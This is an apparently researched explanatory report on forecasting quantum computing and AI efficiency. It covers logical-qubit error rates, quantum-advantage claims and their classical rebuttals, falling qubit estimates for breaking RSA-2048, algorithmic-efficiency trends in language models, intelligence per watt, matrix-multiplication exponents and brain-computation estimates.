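The Spanish company Multiverse Computing has run part of a language model on quantum hardware. In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) added a step to one of the 32 layers in the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The step splits a list of 4,096 numbers into groups of four and rotates each group by a learned amount. A group of four numbers fits into the amplitudes of two qubits, so a quantum computer can perform the rotation. They trained the 6,144 new parameters on ordinary computers and then ran the rotations on a 156-qubit IBM machine.

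The addition lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 1.4 percent, from 8.877 to 8.752. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The perplexity figures come from ordinary computers, because measuring them on the quantum machine would have taken too long. But the quantum machine ran the model well enough to answer two test questions that the original model usually got wrong.

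The quantum computer was extremely slow. It took 3 minutes and 6 seconds to do the rotations for one token, and a full answer, including reading the question, took about 4 hours and 24 minutes. Each token required rotating 1,024 groups of four numbers, which takes 16,384 multiplications, so the quantum computer did about 88 per second. It did roughly two millionths of the model's arithmetic, and ordinary hardware did the rest.

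Aizpurua and colleagues say that a classical computer can easily simulate two-qubit circuits and that they claim no computational advantage. The improvement came from the extra trained parameters, which work just as well on a GPU. They expect quantum hardware to help only with larger groups of qubits, where a circuit with few settings could perform a rotation that takes a huge number of parameters to describe classically. Errors currently prevent this. In simulations of a smaller model with the IBM machine's error rates, two-qubit rotations worked almost perfectly, but with three qubits perplexity rose 35-fold and the text stopped making sense.

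## How predictable is progress in quantum machines?

The errors that limited Multiverse's language model to two-qubit rotations also limit every other use of quantum computers. Engineers can suppress errors by using more physical qubits for each logical qubit. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how quickly errors fall as engineers add physical qubits to each logical qubit, how many qubits machines will have, and how many qubits tasks will need.

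### Storing a logical qubit

Google's Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits, passed an important storage test in December 2024. The Quantum Insider's *Google Quantum AI* (2024) reported that a logical qubit on Willow made fewer errors when built from more physical qubits. This only happens if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, because every extra qubit can also fail. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), Google reported a record low of 772 errors per million rounds of error checking on Willow. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) notes that Google's main 2024 result involved no operations on the logical qubit, and Google worked out the corrections after each run instead of during it.

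Helios, built by Quantinuum, uses 98 electrically charged barium atoms (ions) and can move them around to pair any two. In October 2026, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues reported in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* that they had used it to store logical qubits of three sizes for 20 rounds at a time. The code distance in the table measures protection. A code of distance 3 can correct one faulty qubit, distance 5 can correct two, and distance 7 can correct three.

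| Code distance | Data qubits | With checking qubits | Runs | Failed runs | Errors per million rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

The record error rate of five per million rounds is based on three failed runs, so the true rate could easily be from three to nine per million rounds.

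Lavasani and colleagues also ran random sequences of operations on pairs of logical qubits. At distance 5, errors were about 14 times rarer than on bare physical qubits. But the sequences used only Clifford gates, a restricted set that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. Useful quantum algorithms also need other gates, such as the T gate, and the group's stated next step is to make these reliably. They too worked out the corrections afterwards, although some of the methods they tested were fast enough to keep up with the machine.

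Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved, called the result "a significant milestone" in an announcement by Quantinuum (2026). He said the logical qubit was nearly 100 times better than its physical parts, and a scaled-up version could be reliable enough for useful work with fewer than a million physical qubits.

Helios makes about 150 times fewer errors per round than Willow, but each round takes thousands of times longer. The neural networks that Lavasani and colleagues tested take up to half a millisecond per round to work out corrections, which the team describes as about ten times faster than Helios produces the data. A round on Helios therefore takes several milliseconds, compared with about a microsecond on a superconducting chip.

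### Counting logical qubits

The number of logical qubits a machine provides can vary widely with the level of error correction. When Helios launched, The Quantum Insider's *Illuminating Helios* (2025) reported that the machine's 98 physical qubits had produced 94 logical qubits, or 48 with full error correction. Helios has room for only one logical qubit at a code distance of 7.

The 94 qubits came from a code with almost no redundancy. Quantinuum's *Skinny Logic* explains that this code can detect errors but not correct them, so users must discard whatever it flags. Nesting two such codes allows some correction and takes two physical qubits per logical qubit. In September 2026, Quantinuum used a code called Helix, which uses ten data qubits per logical qubit. Quantum Computing Report gives its error rate as 46 per million rounds.

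Quantinuum presented the drop from 46 errors to five as a tenfold improvement within a month, but both results came from the same machine, and the second code used 37 data qubits per logical qubit instead of ten. *Scalable logical qubits* (2026) proposes a stricter definition and recommends asking whether a logical qubit outperforms its physical qubits and whether adding more of them would improve it further.

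### IBM's sampling experiment

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits that took about 15 minutes. They said classical computers could not practically do it. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, said that "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era".

The task was sampling, which means producing random strings of bits with the probabilities that a particular quantum circuit gives them. The strings have no use in themselves, but sampling tests whether a quantum computer can do something that classical computers can't. In earlier experiments, it was hard to check that the quantum computer had done the calculation properly if no classical computer could do it.

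In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) start with a circuit made of Clifford gates. They can measure this circuit's quality because a classical computer can simulate it. Extra qubits check for errors, and the group discards every run in which a check fails. They then add T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where the checks can't detect them. This lets them infer a minimum quality for the hard circuit from the measured quality of the easy one.

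The machine therefore detects errors in these "logical" qubits but does not correct them. In a later 64-qubit version, the checks raised the quality of the output 131-fold but cut the rate of usable results 990-fold. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can't scale indefinitely.

Classical computers caught up within weeks. In August, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) reported calculating the exact probabilities of all 2,051 of IBM's published results in 37 minutes on 256 H100s. That is about 159 GPU-hours, or around $375 at the March 2026 rental price. The qubits formed an open line, so the calculation could sweep from one end to the other without holding the full quantum state. IBM and Chicago responded by joining the ends into a ring of 64 qubits with 314 T gates, which defeated this method.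 Manabe, Gu and Pan became co-authors of the revised paper.

The ring result stood until November, when Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, produced the same number of samples on eight GPUs in 864 seconds. IBM's quantum computer had taken 870. Their fidelity, which measures how close an output is to perfect on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.908, while IBM's was at least 0.349.

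Qiu and colleagues found that the checks had made the circuit easier to simulate. T gates have to go where they don't affect the checks, and most such places are near the end of the circuit, where a T gate adds little to the work of simulating it classically. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers. Within a week of the group's submission, the experimenters posted another version with 35 T gates in the first half. Qiu and colleagues can't simulate that version, but its guaranteed fidelity is only 0.162.

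In 2019 Google estimated that a classical computer would need 10,000 years to match a sampling run on its 53-qubit Sycamore chip. Qiu and colleagues recount how later methods cut that to days, then hours, and eventually produced better samples in less time than the chip had taken. Google's estimate for its Willow chip is 10^25 years, but Quantum Outpost, a website that tracks company claims, notes criticism that this ignores the best simulation methods. In September 2026, *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues) estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need over a century to match 19 seconds on an IBM chip. Such estimates assume particular classical methods, so they are upper limits on the time a classical computer needs and a poor basis for forecasting when quantum computers will become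 useful.

Physics simulation is closer to useful work. In *Realizing Error Suppression in Partially Fault-Tolerant Quantum Simulations with IBM Quantum Computers*, Froland, Grabowska and colleagues (2026) simulated a simple model of magnetism with 42 logical qubits. The results were more accurate than the same machine produced without encoding, though this code, too, detects errors without correcting them.

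### Extending the Helios trend

The storage results are a better basis for a forecast because they measure something larger machines will also need. According to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*, Quantinuum estimates that a future ion machine could support 100 logical qubits with about 30,000 physical ones, compared with 900,000 for a superconducting rival. We can roughly check this estimate against the published data.

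Raising the code distance by two lets the code correct one more simultaneous fault, so in theory each such step divides the error rate by the same number. This suppression factor is the threshold error rate divided by the physical one. Lavasani and colleagues estimate it at 12 for Helios. Starting from five errors per million rounds at distance 7:

- Reaching one error per trillion rounds takes a 5-million-fold reduction.
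- Six steps give 12^6, or about 3 million, which falls slightly short. Seven give about 36 million.
- Seven steps of two bring the distance to 21.
- A code of this type uses (3d² + 1)/4 data qubits at distance d, so distance 21 takes (3 × 441 + 1)/4 = 331.

The table repeats the calculation with weaker suppression. The last column adds one checking qubit for each check, as on Helios.

| Suppression factor | Further steps | Distance | Data qubits per logical qubit | Data qubits for 100 | With checking qubits |
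| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 7 | 21 | 331 | 33,100 | 66,100 |
| 6 | 9 | 25 | 469 | 46,900 | 93,700 |
| 2 | 23 | 53 | 2,107 | 210,700 | 421,300 |

The first row is close to Quantinuum's 30,000 only if we count just the data qubits. Quantinuum's announcement also counts only data qubits, giving 37 for a logical qubit that occupied 73 ions. An ion machine might share checking qubits between several logical qubits, though that would make each round slower.

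Willow's code uses 2d² − 1 qubits, including checking qubits, and its suppression factor is about 2. By the same calculation, going from 772 errors per million at distance 7 to one per trillion would take 30 steps and 8,977 qubits per logical qubit, or about 898,000 for 100 logical qubits. That is almost exactly Quantinuum's figure for the superconducting machine. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that Quantinuum's comparison counts checking qubits for the superconducting machine but not for the ion machine. Counting them for both would reduce the ion machine's advantage from 30-fold to about 14-fold.

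Moderate changes in the suppression factor do not change the forecast much. Halving it from 12 to 6 increases the number of qubits by only 42 percent, but a factor of 2 would require more than six times as many qubits as a factor of 12.

It is harder to know whether the factor will hold. Lavasani and colleagues measured three sizes, which gives two steps, and the calculation adds seven more. Errors fell about 14-fold in the first step and just under 8-fold in the second. The smaller second drop could be chance, since there were only 17 failures at distance 5 and three at distance 7, or the gains could already be shrinking. The neural networks gave factors of 7 and 8 on the same data. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports that errors in the Helix code fell only 4.5-fold between distances 3 and 6.

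The calculation also assumes that physical qubits perform as well in a machine with 300 times as many of them. About 36 percent of the error budget on Helios comes from errors in waiting qubits, mostly related to moving the ions. Ions in a larger machine may have to travel further.

Rare events that damage many qubits at once are another danger, because a larger code may not help against them. When Google tested a simpler code on Willow that corrects only one type of error, errors stopped falling because of bursts that came about once an hour, or once in 3 billion rounds. Lavasani and colleagues saw no sign of errors that persist over many rounds, but their distance-7 runs covered only 580,000 rounds. One error per trillion with a few hundred qubits is therefore a reasonable projection if nothing new goes wrong, but experiments have not yet tested the range where Google's problem appeared.

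### The falling cost of breaking RSA-2048

The number of qubits a task needs can also change. The longest record of estimates is for RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that a quantum computer could break by factoring a 2,048-bit number. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that estimates in 2010 were about a billion physical qubits.

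*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million qubits. It assumed superconducting qubits that make one error per thousand operations, and error checks that take a microsecond per round. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) kept these assumptions and cut the number of qubits more than twentyfold.

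Much of the reduction came from a better algorithm. The 2019 method needed about three logical qubits for each bit of the number, or roughly 6,200 in total. In 2024 three other researchers showed that doing the arithmetic approximately, in small pieces, takes only a little more than half a logical qubit per bit. Their version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, up from 3 billion, but Gidney cut the 2 trillion by more than a hundredfold. He also packed idle logical qubits more densely and used a more efficient way of preparing the special states that Toffoli gates consume.

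The next drop came from high-rate codes. Willow's surface code gives every logical qubit its own patch of physical qubits, and each check involves only close neighbours. A high-rate code stores hundreds of logical qubits in one large block, where they share physical qubits and checks. Each check still involves only a few qubits, but these may be far apart, so the hardware needs long-range connections or movable qubits. It is also harder to operate on one logical qubit without disturbing the others in its block.

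*The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine using such codes could break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 qubits, assuming the same physical error rate and speed as Gidney did. In March, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a machine made of neutral atoms moved by laser beams. Its largest code stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits. The paper estimates that 11,000 to 14,000 atoms could break RSA-2048, but the calculation would take years. With 102,000 atoms it would take 97 days if each round took a millisecond, though rounds in recent experiments took several milliseconds.

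The lowest estimate with a practical running time depends on a different kind of qubit. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that their design would need 22,593 "cat qubits". These are superconducting circuits designed to make bit flips, one of the two basic types of error, extremely rare, so the error-correcting code has to correct only the other type. Without a high-rate code the design would need 49,649 qubits, so the new codes roughly halve the number. The change of hardware accounts for most of the remaining saving over Gidney's estimate. But a cat qubit would have to go about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If it went only an hour, the estimate would double to about 45,000.

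| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubit-days | Main source of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million | Starting point |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | up to 7 million | Algorithm, denser storage |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | up to 3 million | High-rate codes |
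| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million | High-rate codes on slower atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | 0.07 million | Cat qubits, high-rate codes |

The fourth column, qubits multiplied by time, falls much less than the number of qubits until the last row. The 2025 calculation takes up to 21 times as long as the 2019 one, mainly because it performs more Toffoli gates and has fewer units preparing the special states those gates consume. A machine's speed also affects how many qubits it needs. Webster and colleagues calculate that a machine with millisecond rounds and the same physical error rate would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month.

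The three 2026 estimates in the table come from Iceberg Quantum, Oratomic and Alice & Bob, companies with a stake in these designs. Their hardware assumptions therefore deserve close examination, though the savings from better algorithms and codes are real.

A change in the number of qubits required can shift a forecast more than progress in hardware does. Suppose that machines have 100 suitable qubits today and that the number doubles every year. They would reach 20 million in almost 18 years, a million in about 13 and 22,593 in about eight. Seven years of theoretical work that cut the requirement from 20 million to 22,593 would have brought the date forward by about a decade.

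The estimates can't keep falling this fast forever. The cat-qubit design already uses only 16 physical qubits for each of its 1,433 logical qubits. Another thousandfold drop would leave 23 physical qubits in total. Further large savings would have to come from algorithms that need fewer logical qubits.

### Company roadmaps

Google met one of its targets on time. Quantum Outpost lists a goal of suppressing errors exponentially with code distance by 2024, which the Willow chip achieved that December. The next milestone on Google Quantum AI's *Our quantum computing roadmap* is a "long-lived logical qubit". Quantum Outpost gives 2026 as the target date and still listed the milestone as pending in May.

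Google looks likely to miss that date. QNI's *Google Quantum AI* defines the milestone as a million operations with less than one error. In October, the result Quantinuum had to beat was still the 772 errors per million rounds of Google's Willow. Quantinuum's Helios, at about five, is much closer to the milestone. Quantum Outpost instead defines the milestone as a lifetime of more than an hour. At a microsecond per round, that is 3.6 billion rounds, which is 3,600 times as demanding.

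IBM missed a target more clearly. It met its goal of building a chip with more than 1,000 qubits in 2023, delivering one with 1,121 that December. Its 2022 roadmap also called for 4,158 qubits in 2025, but IBM dropped that plan in favour of smaller chips with fewer errors. The IBM machine in the July 2026 experiment has 156 qubits. As with clock speeds, the industry had extrapolated qubit counts, but raising them stopped being the best way to improve performance.

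A forecast about qubit quality has been more accurate. It was that within five years, several kinds of logical qubit would be clearly better than their physical parts. Gidney called this prediction "very much on track" in a comment on Aaronson's *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms*. Willow and Helios have since demonstrated such logical qubits with two different technologies.

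The most ambitious promises are for 2029. Quantinuum plans to have Apollo, a machine that can run any quantum algorithm with error correction, available by then. In 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described a computer with 1,000 logical qubits made from a million physical ones. Data Center Dynamics' *Google opens quantum computer data center* reported that it was planned for 2029. To go from Willow's 105 qubits to a million in five years, the number would have to double every four and a half months, whereas Google's chips took five years to go from 53 qubits to 105.

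Google will probably not have a million qubits by 2029, but it may no longer need that many. The largest code from Cain and colleagues would store Pichai's 1,000 logical qubits in fewer than 6,000 data qubits, if Google could connect distant qubits on its chips.

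## How much could better software save?

Between 2019 and 2025, researchers cut the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 more than twentyfold without assuming better hardware. AI developers have made larger savings on existing machines by improving neural network design, training data and training methods. These savings are called gains in algorithmic efficiency.

The simplest way to measure software progress is to compare the computation used to train two models that perform equally well. If one took 10^25 FLOP to train and another, two years later, took 10^24, efficiency rose tenfold, or about 3.2-fold a year. Such pairs are rare, so researchers usually estimate how much performance should have improved from bigger training runs alone, and credit software with the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth,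 as the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In both cases, the remainder also includes any errors in the other figures.

### Estimates from three to sixty times a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and several universities. It covers pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The paper estimates that from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. The uncertainty range is 5 to 14 months per halving, or a saving of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

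Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, estimated the saving at about sixfold a year. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. The study used the overlaps between tests to place every model and test on one scale. It then combined the models' scores with estimates of their training computation to separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better software.

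*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This estimate follows the models that had used the least computation so far to reach each level of capability. It therefore measures how quickly later developers reduce the computation needed to match an ability that someone has already shown. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient training. If so, a later model of only ordinary efficiency would look like a large saving by comparison.

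The choice of performance measure also matters. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the losses he gave for OpenAI's models alongside their scores on a general index of capability.

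| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI's o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o, although its loss was no lower, because OpenAI had added much more reinforcement learning, a later training phase that rewards a model for solving problems. An estimate based only on pretraining misses this kind of gain, which probably explains part of the difference between threefold and sixfold. But models like o1 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so some of the computation saved in training is used up each time someone runs the model.

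Progress isn't steady even on a single measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs and better software both lower the loss, so we can't tell from the curve alone how much each contributed.

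### Claude models under 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models anywhere. Kaplan said that algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years.

The numbers fit that account. Training GPT-4 took roughly 10^25 FLOP, so these models used at most ten times as much. If software efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would have improved by a factor of about 500 in the three and a half years after GPT-4's release.

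The disclosure also affects the published estimates. Most companies keep their training computation secret, so outsiders must estimate it, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. If an analyst estimates that a new model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train when it took 10^26, but has the right figure for an older model, the analyst will underestimate the efficiency gain by a factor of three. The sixfold estimate could therefore be too low, though one company's models aren't enough to establish that. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

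Better software does not necessarily reduce Anthropic's need for hardware. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding a better training method takes many experiments, and a company that learns to train a model with a tenth of the computation can use the rest to train a better one.

### Savings that depend on scale

Some software improvements save much more in a large training run than in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that training has become tens of thousands of times more efficient for developers of the largest models, while efficiency for developers of small models has improved at a pace much closer to that of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses the two main causes.

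One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer in 2017 and 2018. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly, which helps more as models grow and learn from more text.

The other was the correction of a mistake about how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for doing this. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the rule used too little data, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Given 10,000 times as much computation, the old rule makes the model about 800 times bigger but uses only 12 times as much data, while the new rule makes both 100 times bigger. The two rules give similar advice for small budgets but differ more as budgets grow,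 so the correction saves a great deal only in large training runs.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of an algorithm that saves more computation in larger runs. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. In the extreme case that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers, a better algorithm adds nothing until a developer has enough computation to use it.

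*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by contrast, found that the benefit of adding parameters or data had changed negligibly over the years. But it tested for a gradual change, so it may have missed improvements that came in one or two jumps.

The next table shows how much this matters for forecasts. Training a model like GPT-4 would occupy 10,000 H100s for 11.6 days, and the table lists when better software alone would let one H100 do it in the same time. The first row uses the 40 percent annual growth in chip efficiency as a stand-in for the slower progress of small developers.

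| Saving per year | Based on | Years until one chip is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | A pace like that of hardware | 27 |
| 3 times | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | Scores on many tests | 5.1 |
| 16 times | Catch-up, low estimate | 3.3 |
| 60 times | Catch-up, high estimate | 2.2 |

Some evidence supports each of these rates, but none is certain to continue for long enough. A training run on one chip is also small by the standards of the time, so the first row may be closer to the truth than the threefold and sixfold estimates suggest.

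Someone who only wants to run a model is in a better position, because a company can train it in a data centre first. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. One H100 at full speed would need 23 years to do this, but a laptop can run the finished model. A small machine can therefore benefit from savings found at large scale, as long as someone else trains the model on a large machine.

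### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues provide the best evidence on small machines in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025). They tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token. The questions included 500,000 real ChatGPT requests, 500,000 reasoning problems and about 38,000 exam questions. For the chat requests, another AI model judged whether each answer was at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The other questions had reference answers. Software recorded the processor's power draw while the models ran.

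Intelligence per watt is the share of questions answered correctly, divided by average power. The table shows the best small model and local machine of each year. The power column is accuracy divided by intelligence per watt, and is not in the paper.

| Year | Model and machine | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Average power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B, Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 watts |
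| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B, RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 watts |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 watts |

The score rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. The 3.1 is just the rise in accuracy from 23.2 to 71.3 percent, and the 1.7 is the fall in power. The trend can't continue even if AI keeps improving, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so better models can raise the score on these questions by at most another factor of 1.4.

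The 3.1 also isn't a gain in algorithmic efficiency, because the level of performance changed. Measuring that gain would require finding how small a 2025 model could be and still answer 23.2 percent of the questions. The 2025 computer also had more memory, with 128 gigabytes compared to the 2023 card's 24, which it needed to hold a model with 120 billion weights.

The gain per joule was 18-fold, with chips contributing a factor of 5.9. The newer machines finish sooner and draw less power.

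The headline result is that small models could handle 88.7 percent of the chat and reasoning questions. A question counts as handled if any of the 20 or more models got it right, so a user could reach that figure only by knowing in advance which model to use for each question. The best single model handled about 71 percent.

Small models did best at casual chat, where the best of them scored 89.2 percent, against 89.5 percent for the best commercial model tested. On graduate-level exam questions, the commercial model led by 16 percentage points. Engineering and architecture were particularly hard, and about 59 percent of the reasoning problems in that category were not solved by any small model. Progress on the hardest reasoning problems is difficult to judge because the paper gives conflicting figures. Its highest difficulty category also includes any problem that none of its models could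 solve, so scores there are low partly by definition.

The main results also leave out much of what people now use AI for. They cover single questions of up to 32,000 characters, whereas agents work through many steps with far more text in memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran a smaller test with agents and found similar patterns in efficiency. But the study's commercial models date from 2025, and the leading models have improved a lot since. The share of work that a small machine can do depends on what people ask for, and they ask for more as the best models improve.

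Even when a small machine is good enough, it may not save energy. When both ran the same model and answered one question at a time, NVIDIA's B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the Apple computer. Serving 64 questions at once made the B200 another 11 to 20 times more efficient. A desktop with one user can't serve many questions at once, so it can be 20 to 45 times less efficient than a busy data centre running the same model.

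The saving comes from using a smaller model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million questions, sending each one to a small local model if that model could answer it correctly, and otherwise to a large model in a data centre. Always choosing the right model cut energy use by 80 percent, and choosing correctly four times out of five cut it by 64 percent. So a lot of today's chat could move to small machines, but the data centre would still handle the harder fifth of questions.

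### Multiplying matrices in fewer steps

Neural networks spend nearly all their time multiplying matrices, so a faster way to do it might reduce the computation all of AI needs. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.37. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that OpenAI released methods in October 2026 with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25, and a proof in November that no exact method can go lower. An internal AI model wrote both papers.

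The proof is by contradiction. If the exponent were smaller, one could compress the circuits that check lists for repeated entries below a size that earlier work had proved necessary.

The textbook method needs 10^12 multiplications to multiply two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each. With the new exponent of 2.25, the number seems to fall to 10,000^2.25, or 10^9, which would be a 1,000-fold saving.

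But an exponent only describes how the work grows. The number of operations is n^2.25 times a constant, which can be enormous. If the constant were 1,000, the new method would save nothing on these matrices. If it were a million, the new method would only match the standard one at 100 million rows, and a single matrix of that size takes up 20 petabytes with 16-bit numbers. A Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), notes that the November result offers no faster method for practical use. It also gives the exact lower bound, half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions. For these matrices that is 500 million, so even a perfect method could not reduce the multiplications more than 2,000-fold.

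Memory sets a much tighter limit. At full speed, an H100 takes 2.0 milliseconds to multiply the two matrices by the textbook method. Reading them from memory and writing the result moves 600 megabytes, which takes about 0.18 milliseconds. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the job would be only 11 times faster.

Strassen's method shows how memory traffic can outweigh a saving in arithmetic. It divides each matrix into four blocks and multiplies seven pairs of blocks instead of eight, but it needs 18 additions of blocks instead of four. On the H100, one round saves an eighth of the multiplication time, or 0.25 milliseconds. If each addition reads its blocks from memory and writes its result back, the 18 additions move 2.7 gigabytes and take 0.8 milliseconds. The method would then save time only for matrices with more than about 32,000 rows. Programmers can lower that threshold by merging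 the additions with the multiplications.

Low precision causes another problem for Strassen's method, which adds entries together before it multiplies them. The sum of two 4-bit numbers can need five bits. By the square rule, a 5-bit multiplier is about 1.56 times as big as a 4-bit one, so seven of them take more circuitry than eight 4-bit multipliers. A chip could round the sums back to four bits instead, but the errors would build up over repeated rounds. The errors are worst when the method subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error.

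A language model serving one user gains nothing from these methods, because it multiplies each matrix by a single column of numbers. It uses each weight only once, so there is no repeated work to save. The 1,000-fold figure is correct as a statement about exponents, but a forecaster who used it to estimate future hardware would be wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of what one H100 draws. The brain is the strongest evidence that great ability does not require a data centre, and therefore that today's AI software wastes most of the computation it uses. The strength of this evidence depends on how much computation the brain does.

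Joseph Carlsmith examined this in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between these cells, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If imitating each signal's effect takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

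The table compares this range with the H100's 16-bit speed.

| Brain's computation (FLOP per second) | H100s needed to match it | Power of those chips | More energy-efficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 7 watts | The chip, by 3 times |
| 10^15 | 1 | 700 watts | The brain, by 35 times |
| 10^17 | 100 | 70 kilowatts | The brain, by 3,500 times |

At the low end of the range, chips are already more efficient than the brain, and only software is missing. At the high end, the brain does 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, almost exactly the limit Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional (CMOS) chips using 4-bit numbers. Even then, an ideal chip might match the brain.

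Memory makes the comparison less favourable to the chip. If each synapse stores one byte, the brain holds 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so matching the brain's storage would take at least 1,250 of them, however much arithmetic is needed.

People disagree about whether the brain is close to a physical limit. Dividing its 20 watts by the number of signals per second gives between 2 × 10^-14 and 2 × 10^-12 joules per signal. At body temperature, that is 7 million to 700 million times the Landauer limit, which suggests that a much more efficient brain is possible.

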